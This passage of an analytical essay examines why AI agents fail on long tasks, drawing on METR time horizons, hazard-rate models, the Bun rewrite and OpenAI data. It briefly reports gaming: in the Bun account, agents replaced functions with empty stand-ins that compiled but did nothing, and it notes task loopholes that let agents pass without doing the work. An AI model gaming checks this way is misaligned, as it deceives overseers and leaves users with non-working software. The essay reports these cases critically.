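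This supports another reply to the programming argument, that tests and compilers can check work without setting out its steps. Feng and colleagues wrote their tests from each task's description, not from their own solution. A test might check that a web service accepts connections, for example, but the agent had to work out how to build the service. In the Tower of Hanoi, checking a move is much closer to finding it. After the smallest disk has moved, only one legal move leaves that disk in place, so a program that can recognise the right move has practically found it.

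Writing tests takes work too. Each task took about 40 hours to prepare, including the instructions, the tests and a sample solution, whereas an expert could do the task in about 17 hours. The agents also seem to have received results from the same tests used to score them, and many users have no such tests. Repeated attempts with test results were also slower, taking Claude Code 44 minutes on average, compared with 15 minutes with a plan.

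Feng and colleagues also read 50 failed runs, mostly by Codex and Claude Code. The agent often made a superficial change, reran the command, got the same error and repeated this until it ran out of steps. An agent can learn from a test result that something is wrong, but not necessarily that it needs to replace its whole plan. People's advice may have helped partly by pointing out when a new plan was needed.

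### One engineer and 535,496 lines of code

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger job that relied on tests. Bun is software that runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. With up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, the translation took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

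He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release Anthropic model, so he isn't a neutral witness. But his account is unusually detailed about who decided what.

| Part of the work | What Sumner specified | What the agents decided |
|---|---|---|
| Translation rules | Keep Bun's structure and behaviour; three hours of discussion about how Zig patterns map to Rust | The text of the guide, and proposals for how long each piece of data stays in memory |
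| Translation | One agent writes, two look for faults, one applies corrections | The Rust code for 1,448 files |
| Compiler errors | Work through one package at a time | Repairs for about 16,000 errors |
| Tests | Every test in the existing suite has to pass | The repair for each failure |
| Merging | When the new version replaces the old one | – |

Sumner did write programs in a literal sense. He set up about 50 loops that took tasks from a list, gave them to agents, collected reviews and had another agent apply the corrections. The loops set the order of the work but didn't determine what the Rust code should be. Zig programmers manage memory by hand, so the Zig code often didn't specify how long a piece of data had to last, and the agents had to work this out by tracing how the program used it. The loops left steps like this, which need judgement, to the model.

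A critic could answer that the Zig code was a complete specification written by people. It described what Bun does, not how to do the translation, but it gave every agent a working original to check its file against. Agents could also translate many files in parallel, so the longest chain of dependent steps was probably much shorter than the project's 6,502 commits (saved changes) suggest. Few long tasks come with such an original or divide so easily.

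Willison (2026) calls Bun's test suite "a crucial enabling factor". The suite is written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so it could test the Rust version exactly as it had tested the Zig version. It made almost 1.4 million checks on one Linux system. Unlike Feng and colleagues, Sumner didn't have to prepare tests, because the suite already existed.

But tests and compilers weren't enough to keep the work on course. For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the loops and had Claude change them when something went wrong. When told to get the code to compile, the agents began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and both habits stopped within a few hours. Earlier, agents sharing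 a folder had interfered with one another's unfinished work, so he had Claude add a rule against the commands responsible.

The tests also missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation and broke after it, and reports that the team has fixed them all. In one case, the agents put an instruction that updates part of Bun's development server inside a debugging check. Rust leaves such checks out of release versions, so the feature worked only in debugging versions.

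Sumner's corrections were mostly general rules about how to work, like those a manager might give human programmers, and did not spell out the steps of the translation. They still count against a claim of full autonomy, because he had to notice each problem before the agents could avoid it. A similar project with another agent monitoring in his place would be better evidence that models can manage without such help.

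### What people contribute during a task

People can also step in while an agent is working, without writing checkpoints beforehand. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, among successful tasks within the company estimated to take a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention.

OpenAI concludes that agents still need "significant human steering", especially on complex tasks. The figure is weaker evidence for this than the wording suggests, because some interventions may have been unnecessary and the report doesn't define what counts as one. An automated classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

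Frequent interventions fit poorly with the argument that people programmed the agents. If people had specified a complete algorithm in advance, they would not have needed to step in later. They are also very unlikely to have dictated every step during the work, because by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. But people still chose the research priorities and judged the results, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

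Knowing what people said when they intervened would help. If they mostly supplied facts the agent couldn't have known, better context might have made the interventions unnecessary. If they often corrected mistakes, that would suggest the agent recovers poorly from errors. The programming argument would apply only if people often had to tell the agent exactly what to do next.

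## How agents fail on real long tasks

OpenAI groups its agents' tasks by the hours a person would need. Research has no fixed number of steps, and two agents may reach the same result by very different routes. METR measures programming work the same way, and its results have become the main evidence on whether agents fail at a constant rate as tasks get longer.

### METR's time horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An agent then makes six independent attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success at length *t* is

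1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>).

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* determines how steeply success falls around it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. A task also has to be a coherent unit that can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems and the agent has to know what it has already tried.

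| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

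METR (2026) published the first four values in January, before it corrected an error in March that had affected its measurements. The value for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the value for Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The intervals are wide at the top because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January set take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. Only five tasks in the set take 16 hours or more, so METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable.

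Higher figures exist, but they are extrapolations. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduces an estimate by 80,000 Hours founder Benjamin Todd, derived from an index of general capability, that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

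### Ord's half-life

A hazard rate is the probability of failing in the next moment, given success so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate for every minute that a person would need for the task. If the agent's half-life is *h*, it completes a task of length *t* with probability

2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>.

This is the compounding formula with task length measured in minutes of human work instead of steps, so the success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, the half-life. Ord found that the formula fitted METR's early data well.

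One easily checked prediction of the model is that every agent's 80% horizon should be about 0.32 of its 50% horizon, *h*, however capable the agent is. The 80% horizon is the length *t* at which 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup> = 0.8, so *t* = *h* log<sub>2</sub>(1.25), or about 0.32*h*.

Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit this prediction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that on METR's original set of tasks, the model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon only 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With the same 50% horizon, a constant failure rate would have given an 80% horizon of 93 minutes and only 6% failures on 27-minute tasks. Opus 4.5 failed about 20% of those tasks, according to METR's curve.

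The evidence from Mythos Preview is weaker. Naam puts its 80% horizon at about four hours, at most a quarter of its estimated 50% horizon of 16 hours or more. But if the true 50% horizon were 8.5 hours, at the lower end of METR's interval, the ratio would be 0.47, which is not too low.

Faulty tasks may explain some of the discrepancy for Opus 4.5, because the 27-minute figure predates METR's January revision of its task set. In that revision, METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53. Most of these had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. If a scoring error makes a short task impossible to pass, it lowers the 80% horizon even when the agent makes no mistake.

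### A hazard rate that falls

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical researchers use for the lifetimes of machines and patients. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is

exp(−(*t*/λ)<sup>*k*</sup>),

where λ sets the timescale and *k* the shape. If *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If *k* is above 1, the rate rises with length, as it does for a car part that wears out. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls, so an agent that has come through the early part of a task is less likely to fail later.

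Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every model. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for the people METR had tested. The table shows what these values imply, with the middle columns given as fractions of the 50% horizon.

| *k* | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at ten times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 0.32 | 1/69 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 (typical of agents) | 0.15 | about 1/1,200 | 6% |
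| 0.37 (people) | 0.05 | about 1/93,000 | 20% |

For a given 50% horizon, an agent with a lower *k* succeeds more often on tasks longer than that horizon and less often on shorter ones. If the 50% horizon is 289 minutes, the 99% horizon is about four minutes with a constant failure rate (*k* = 1) but only 15 seconds if *k* is 0.6.

These results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all. He was persuaded because every model's *k* was significantly below 1. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He also noted that newer models had a lower hazard rate at every length but about the same *k*.

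Ord expected Opus 4.5 to have a *k* closer to the human value, because the ratio of 0.09 between its two horizons corresponds to a *k* of about 0.48. He was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate was instead similar to those for other agents. Ord suspects noise, because there is little data on any single model.

The Weibull curve also may not be the right one. Hamilton compared it with METR's curve on 14 language models, and each curve fitted better for seven of them. The two curves nearly coincide at moderate success rates but differ greatly at the extremes. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. He concludes that nobody really knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability, which much useful work requires.

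### Unequal tasks can produce the same curve

Hamilton and Ord interpret a *k* below 1 as a failure rate that falls while the agent works. But METR's data record only whether each attempt succeeded and how long a person would have needed, not when an attempt went wrong. The curve therefore compares tasks of different lengths rather than tracking the failure rate within a single task.

Differences in difficulty between tasks can be enough to flatten such a curve, as they can with LeCun's formula. Suppose an agent's hazard rate stays constant during each task, but its half-life is 11 minutes on a fifth of the tasks and seven hours on the others. It then completes 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of those that take 4 hours 49 minutes, which are the two horizons of Opus 4.5.

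Every Weibull curve with a *k* below 1 is mathematically identical to an average of exponential curves with different constant rates. METR therefore could not separate the two explanations from the shape of the curve alone, however much data it collected on success and length. Hamilton acknowledges the related problem that length and difficulty are almost the same thing in METR's data.

METR has other evidence that tasks differ greatly. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it passed all six attempts on about a third, failed all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had the same half-life on all of these tasks, it would have passed all six attempts on at most 7% of them and failed all six on at most 5%.

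So roughly two thirds of GPT-5's failures at this length were on tasks it never completed. Retrying wouldn't have helped on those tasks, just as voting doesn't remove correlated errors. Compounding may still have caused some of these failures. An agent with a half-life of 11 minutes would succeed at a two-hour task about once in 2,000 attempts, which would look the same as never succeeding. But then the error rate would have to vary greatly between tasks, and a single rate for each agent would predict little.

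The lower *k* for people may have a similar cause. METR hired many professionals with different skills, so the human results pool different people as well as different tasks. Someone who knows the field will probably finish even a long task, while someone who doesn't may fail a short one. The gap between 0.37 and 0.6 therefore isn't good evidence that people recover from mistakes better than agents, although they may.

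To settle this question, researchers need to know when each attempt went wrong. Chen and colleagues found that researchers increasingly examine the trajectory, the full record of what an agent did, because a single pass-or-fail result is less informative as tasks get longer. Chen and colleagues also warn of a new source of error. If developers use the same definition of progress to train agents and to evaluate them, a mistake in that definition will affect both training and evaluation.

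### Success rates inside AI companies

Real work shows the same slow decline. OpenAI estimated in November 2026 how often its agents completed research tasks on their own.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

At a constant hazard rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If the longer tasks were twice as long on average, the success rate would have fallen from 46% to 21% in October and from 23% to 5% in March. Under the same assumption, *k* is about 0.45 in both months.

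The tasks were clearly unequal in difficulty here too. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The gaps between monitoring and the other two are much larger than the 11-point gap between the two lengths in October.

Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's horizons give a misleading picture of real work. He calculates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes for tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

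Part of this gap may come from different ways of measuring time. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam says a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' estimates assume a specialist, a 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold. The low figures are also less surprising given the Weibull curve through OpenAI's two October values. The curve reaches 80% success at about ten minutes, so an agent that completes nearly half of three-hour tasks can have an 80% horizon that short.

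The kind of work probably explains the rest of the gap. METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work, which often involves other people and goals that no program can score.

### Judgement and expertise

None of these curves shows why longer tasks are harder. Longer tasks may require more judgement or more specialised knowledge. They also leave more room for random failures, expose a model to more of its own mistakes, and require better management of time and resources. Random failure is compounding error in LeCun's sense, and self-conditioning is a context problem, but a lack of judgement or knowledge is neither.

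A one-minute programming task may consist of a single short function with an obvious right answer. An eight-hour task usually involves design decisions that no test checks directly. An agent with bad judgement would fail at the longer task even if it never made a slip and had perfect context throughout.

METR's November update included tasks of this kind. Models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument presumably takes few steps, so accumulated errors probably don't explain that result. This is some evidence that poor judgement limits agents even on short tasks.

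In an earlier METR trial, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of its runs. METR's reviewers then examined 15 of its submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was good enough for the project to accept without changes.

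| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults in the code's quality | 64% | 50% |

If earlier mistakes had caused these faults, the faults should be much more common in the submissions that failed. The rates were similar in both groups except for the main function, although four submissions is a very small sample. The agent seems to have neglected several separate requirements, and a submission had to meet all of them. The chance of success then falls as the number of requirements grows, much as it does with the number of steps in a chain, but no error causes another.

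Some of these failures could still be context problems. METR suggests that project-specific instructions with good examples might have narrowed the gap. The reviewers estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed the tests. The trial used a model from early 2025, so it doesn't show how often newer models have the same faults.

Longer tasks may also require knowledge that the model lacks. METR excludes tasks that people can easily split up, so many of its long tasks are specialised problems in cryptography or machine learning. Models know a lot about both fields, so missing knowledge is a less likely explanation for METR's results, but it may matter more in other work. Employees draw on earlier conversations, unwritten habits and familiarity with the company's code. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee without that background could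 do in two hours. An agent that fails at a real job because it lacks this background has insufficient context, and a harness could supply some of what is missing if somebody has written it down.

### Random failures and the agent's own mistakes

Compounding is probably part of the explanation, since agents usually take more steps on longer tasks. METR's original paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. These correspond to a lower *e* and a higher *r* in the two-state model of error and recovery.

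But the number of steps an agent takes isn't proportional to the time a person needs, and agents are much more likely to fail per minute of that time in some fields than in others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons grew exponentially in other fields too, but their lengths differed. METR expects horizons across all paid work to span several orders of magnitude. A theory that failures are random has to explain why the error rate varies so much between fields. Differences in judgement or training are obvious candidates.

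Self-conditioning and the loss of accuracy in long contexts should both make the hazard rate rise during a task, so a simple version of either explanation predicts a *k* above 1. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every model. Both explanations could still be right, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks lowers the fitted *k* and can hide a hazard rate that rises within each task.

*Vending-Bench* (2025), in which agents run a simulated vending machine business, found no clear link between when an agent broke down and when its context window became full. It is therefore unlikely that most breakdowns begin when old text no longer fits in the window. The result is weaker evidence against context problems in general, because models can lose accuracy long before the window is full.

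Luo, Zhang and colleagues found signs of both model limits and context-management problems in *UltraHorizon*. Their agents had to discover hidden rules by exploring three different environments. Runs averaged more than 35,000 tokens and 60 tool calls in the standard version, and more than 200,000 tokens and 400 tool calls in the largest. People scored much higher than the agents, and simple scaling did not solve the problem.

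Luo and colleagues sorted the agents' errors into eight types and traced them to gaps in basic abilities and to what they call "in-context locking". This term suggests that agents stay committed to ideas already in their context, much as the models in the conversations studied by Laban and Hayashi kept relying on their early guesses. A fresh context might free an agent from a wrong idea about the rules. But in a discovery task, the history also contains the observations that support or refute each idea, so a harness can't simply delete it.

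### Managing time and resources

In some long tasks, an agent has to get the best result it can with a fixed amount of time or computing power. In an eight-hour machine-learning task, for example, it has to choose which experiments to run and when to give up on an approach, choices that rarely arise in a five-minute task. Models often misjudge how much time has passed and tend to persist with a method that isn't working.

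A harness can fix part of this by showing the agent a clock and its remaining budget. Getting the agent to recognise that an approach has failed is harder. The agents in *LongCLI-Bench* that kept repeating a failed repair saw the same error message each time, so missing information probably doesn't explain why they persisted.

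## How to test whether the limit lies beyond practical use

An agent can fail at a long task because its context is cluttered, because a step is unreliable, or because a decision needed better judgement. To separate these causes, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others fixed.

The table lists five such experiments and what each explanation predicts. "Constant error rate" means that the model makes errors equally often at every step, however good its context.

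| Experiment | If the context is to blame | If the error rate is constant | If later steps are harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from a correct state in a fresh context | Error rate returns to its starting value | Error rate stays the same | Error rate stays high |
| Pad an early step to the length of a late one | Error rate rises to that of the late step | No change | No change |
| Correct the history without shortening it | Error rate falls if past mistakes caused the rise | No change | No change |
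| Replace people's checkpoints with the model's own | Little loss if the model's notes are sufficient | Little loss | Large loss if people had supplied the judgement |
| Repeat a single step many times | Fewer errors with a short context | Errors scattered over all steps | The same steps fail again and again |

All three explanations may be partly right, so the size of each effect matters more than whether it exists. The experiments need a reliable way to check each step, but they need not be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, an experimenter needs about 4,700 checked steps in each condition. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) calculated an average cost of $0.11 per model call for coding agents. At that rate, each condition would cost about $500.

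### Restarting from a correct state

In a restart test, software stops an agent after, say, 500 steps, replaces its work with a correct version and opens a fresh context containing everything the next step needs. The experimenter then compares the restarted agent's error rate over the next few steps with that of an agent that continued without interruption. Comparing it only with the error rate on the first steps of the task would be misleading, because step 501 may be harder than step 1.

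A restart changes both the work and the context, so researchers have to vary the two separately. In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) did most of this with real software bugs. They collected 100 chains of related bugs, nearly all three bugs long, from 54 Python projects and tested seven models on them in three versions of a harness.

| Code from earlier fixes | Context | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
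| The project's own correct fixes | Fresh for each bug | 58.9% |
| The agent's fixes | Fresh for each bug | 36.5% |
| The agent's fixes | Full history kept | 36.9% |

Starting from correct code made a large difference, while a fresh context made almost none on average. GPT-5.5 fixed 61% of first bugs and 76% of third bugs when it started from correct code, so the later bugs weren't harder in themselves. When it started from its own code, it fixed 63% of first bugs and 28% of third bugs.

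Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each bug from correct code, and in 17.0% when they built on their own code. Their error rate therefore rose little as long as all their earlier fixes were right. Assuming three bugs per chain, the averages also imply that after failing one of the first two bugs, agents fixed the third at most about 8% of the time when working on their own code, and at least 56% of the time when given correct code. In the two-state model of error and recovery, *e* hardly changed and *r* was close to zero.

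Some of this gap comes from missing information. In one chain, the official fix changed five files but the bug report mentioned only two, and a later test depended on the other three. Jin and colleagues also kept only chains in which another model could fix most of the bugs when it started from correct code, which favours the correct-code condition.

The paper attributes 48% of failures on later bugs to the agent's earlier work, because the same model fixed those bugs when it started from correct code. This probably overstates the share, since an agent that fixes a bug 60% of the time can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next by chance.

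*AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs of agents operating a phone, up to a point just before or just after the first mistake, and let other agents continue. Starting before the mistake rather than after it raised success by 8.8 percentage points when the mistake had come after three steps or fewer, but by only 3.4 points when it had come after seven or more. Some agents did not do measurably worse when they started after the mistake. In the larger of two sets of cases, Gemini Flash 3.8 completed 58% of tasks from just before the mistake and 62% from just after it. These effects are much smaller than in *ChainSWE*, perhaps because a wrong tap on a phone is easier to undo than a bad change to a program.

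*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses restarts to help agents recover from failures. Its harness saves the context and the environment together, so an agent can return to an earlier point with information about its failed attempt. This raised success on long engineering assignments, but it can't replace a restart test because the agent also learns from the failure.

### Padding the context and changing the history

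In a padding test, an agent attempts an easy early step with its context filled to the length it would have at a late step. A correct record of similar work would be better filler than the essays and blank spaces that Du and colleagues used, because it is closer to what the context contains late in a real task. If the padded step fails as often as the late one, the length of the context and the ordinary clutter in it can explain the whole rise in errors.

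*ProgramDistill* (2026) offers indirect evidence from programming tasks in which one repair depends on another. Average scores fell from 83.4% at a depth of one to 23.1% at a depth of eight, while the median prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens. Most of that growth came by depth four, but scores kept falling afterwards. Among tasks with prompts of similar length, deeper tasks also had lower scores.

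If a task of depth eight contains eight repairs, each as hard as the one at depth one, a constant error rate predicts a score of 0.834<sup>8</sup>, or 23.4%. This almost exactly matches the measured result without assuming any effect from context. The match may be a coincidence, since recovery from errors and a rising error rate could cancel out.

*ProgramDistill* compares existing runs, so it can't fully separate length from difficulty. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), Claude Code's pass rate fell from 41.9% in its shortest runs to 3.2% in its longest, but agents also work longer on harder tasks. *SWE-Marathon* also pooled all the agents and ranked runs by token use within each task. The fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. Most of the apparent effect of length may therefore come from difficulty.

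Sinha and colleagues removed and inserted errors in the history of a simple sum, and the same method would help with real agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4's edits to programs eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Self-conditioning could explain this, but so could a few hard-to-edit files. An experimenter could insert a record of a failed edit that never happened. If the next edit then fails more often, the history is causing the extra failures.

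Such a test should include thinking models. Self-conditioning disappeared in the Qwen3 models when they reasoned in writing, but Lim and colleagues found that reasoning had mixed effects when models continued phone tasks after a mistake. In the smaller set of cases, it lowered Gemini Flash 3.0's success rate from 41% to 28% and raised GPT-5.6 Terra's from 28% to 45%. The researchers suggest that reasoning helps only models trained with reinforcement learning on graphical interfaces. Because every case started after the mistake, the comparison can't separate reasoning's effect on recovery from its effect on phone use in general.

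### Replacing checkpoints and repeating steps

Researchers could test the objection that checkpoints are programming by running the same tasks with checkpoints written by people, with checkpoints written by the model, and with none. The restarts should come at the same points in the first two conditions. If the model's checkpoints work about as well as the human-written ones, the objection is much weaker. If they work no better than having none, people supplied the essential part.

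A second version could let the model choose when to restart. Pushkin and Abbé gave models a puzzle position, let them make any number of moves, and restarted them from the position they had written. On the larger Checkers Jumping puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better this way than with one call per move and no voting, while the other models generally did worse. GPT-5.2 could therefore choose useful stopping points, although people still supplied the strategy and the format.

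Summaries were less successful in *ChainSWE*. Agents building on their own code fixed 27.7% of third bugs when they had the full transcript of their work on that bug, 20.6% when the model summarised long transcripts, and 17.5% when sub-agents viewed and edited the files.

Repeating single steps shows how far voting could reduce the errors that remain. Suppose that a model fails a fraction ε of steps on average, and that ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same step. Both attempts then fail with probability

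ε² + ρε(1 − ε).

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) uses an error rate of ε = 5.5% and an error correlation of ρ = 0.12 as an illustration. With these values, two attempts would both fail 0.9% of the time, compared with 0.3% if errors were independent.

Voting fails on steps that the model usually gets wrong. In this example, those steps make up about 0.7% of the total if the correlation comes from steps that always fail, and at most 3.1% whatever its source. Even with unlimited votes, the 50% horizon would be about 100 steps in the first case and could be as short as 22 steps at the 3.1% upper limit. An experimenter needs many attempts at each step to tell these cases apart, because two attempts give only the correlation.

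Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote over complete answers only slightly increased the number of additions a model could do. Correlated errors may be the reason, but with long sums there are also few correct answers to vote for.

### What would show a true ceiling

Evidence for a true ceiling would need to show a nonzero minimum per-step error rate that remains even when every step has a short, correct and sufficient context. That minimum would also have to stay the same across several generations of models, with larger thinking budgets and after training on long tasks.

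An error rate that keeps falling toward zero can look similar at first to one that levels off at a fixed minimum. Suppose the error rate is 1.6% per step and halves with each generation. The 50% horizon, the task length at which half of attempts succeed, is 43 steps in the first generation, 173 in the third and 1,386 in the sixth. If a fixed 0.2% is added to each rate, the horizons are 38, 116 and 277 steps, and no later generation can exceed 347. Three generations would hardly be enough to distinguish the two cases, but six probably would be.

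The checker has to be more accurate than the model. If 0.2% of the answers in the key are wrong, even a perfect model will appear to have an error floor of 0.2%. Researchers should also look at which steps fail. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models mostly had trouble with different steps, which is a reason to doubt that those steps have a floor common to all models.

No published series seems to measure the same minimal step across several model generations while varying thinking and training. METR's time horizons cover many generations, but they combine judgement, context and recovery in one number. Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on single Tower of Hanoi moves for several models, but only at one point in time. Repeating the running-total experiments on 2026 models would be a good start.

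Pushkin and Abbé cite a 2023 result by Press and colleagues that could suggest a floor on errors. Larger models answered single factual questions better, but the gap between their success on those questions and on questions that combined two of them did not shrink. The result predates thinking models.

A floor could also be specific to one design, and a floor found only in ordinary transformers would not be a limit of learned models in general. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3-Next, which combines standard attention with another mechanism, could do more additions in one answer than larger models that use only standard attention.

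### How much evidence a claim of reliability needs

A run without errors sets only an upper bound on the error rate. Setting the chance of no errors in *n* independent steps, (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

*e* ≈ 3/*n*.

For the 1,048,575 moves of the Tower of Hanoi run, the bound on the error rate is about one error in 350,000 steps. The guaranteed 50% horizon is therefore about 240,000 steps, less than a quarter of the run's length, and the guaranteed 99% horizon is only about 3,500 steps. A single error in the run would have raised the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

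These guarantees apply only to steps of the same kind. A million correct disk moves are almost no evidence of the error rate for edits to a program. The guarantees also require the steps to be independent, but the errors in that run were partly correlated.

Testers can avoid both assumptions about steps by measuring success on complete runs. If a system succeeds on about 300 runs in a row, they can be 95% confident that it succeeds at least 99% of the time. The runs still have to be independent, and the tasks have to be a fair sample of the work people want done.

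### How many steps practical work takes

Logs from coding agents give a rough idea of how long a useful chain is. Zhu and colleagues recorded about 357,000 model calls by Claude Code and Codex for 43 developers. An average request took 8.8 calls and 4.3 minutes, or about two calls a minute. At that rate, an agent working without a break would make about 1,000 calls in an eight-hour day.

In the table, each call counts as one step. The last column gives the number of calls that must run without a fatal error to demonstrate 99% reliability with 95% confidence.

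| Continuous agent work | Calls | Fatal error rate for 50% success | Fatal error rate for 99% success | Calls needed to show 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day (8 hours) | 1,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| One month (21 days) | 21,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 2.1 million | 6.3 million |
| One year (250 days) | 250,000 | 1 in 360,000 | 1 in 25 million | 75 million |

People currently use agents much less intensively. *Codified Context* (2026) reports 16,522 agent turns over 70 days on one program, or about 7,000 a month. *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of records from agents on GitHub, averages 45.6 tool calls per session.

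Unattended chains are shorter still, because people usually look at the result of each request. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, 99% of requests needed no more than 86 calls after the first. Anthropic found that in early January 2026, only one in a thousand turns in interactive Claude Code sessions lasted longer than about 45 minutes, which would be roughly 90 calls at the same rate.

Some runs are longer. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an agent that worked on a design tool for about 25 hours without interruption, which would be about 3,000 calls at two calls a minute. In early 2026, most practical use therefore involved chains of up to about 100 steps between human checks, and experiments ran to thousands of steps.

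The table counts only fatal errors, so a system that repairs some of its errors can make more of them. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that operated computers and websites. The agents repaired 55% of their errors on computer tasks and 33% on web tasks without help. If all the other errors were fatal, the agents could make about 2.2 times as many errors as the table allows on computer tasks and 1.5 times as many on web tasks. But a system that errs on one step in 1,000 would have to repair about 99.7% of its errors to have an even chance of finishing a year's work.

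*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes recovery as a race between repair and permanent damage. If, at each step, a system repairs an error with probability *r* and the error becomes permanent with probability *b*, then about *b*/(*r* + *b*) of errors become permanent. To keep that share to 3 in 1,000, repair has to be over 300 times as likely as permanent damage.

Programming may allow this more often than other work, because software can keep old versions and run tests. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes an experiment at Cursor in which hundreds of agents built a web browser with 10 million tool calls in a week. The agents fixed one another's mistakes, and Lin says the error rate stayed "small and constant" but gives no measured rate. The browser was also an experiment that was expected to have flaws. Because the agents worked in parallel, the longest dependent chain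 was much shorter than 10 million steps.

### Obstacles to the tests

Long chains of real tasks are scarce. Jin and colleagues searched six collections of software bugs and found no usable chain longer than five tasks. Joining unrelated tasks would make longer chains, but an error in one task would not affect the next.

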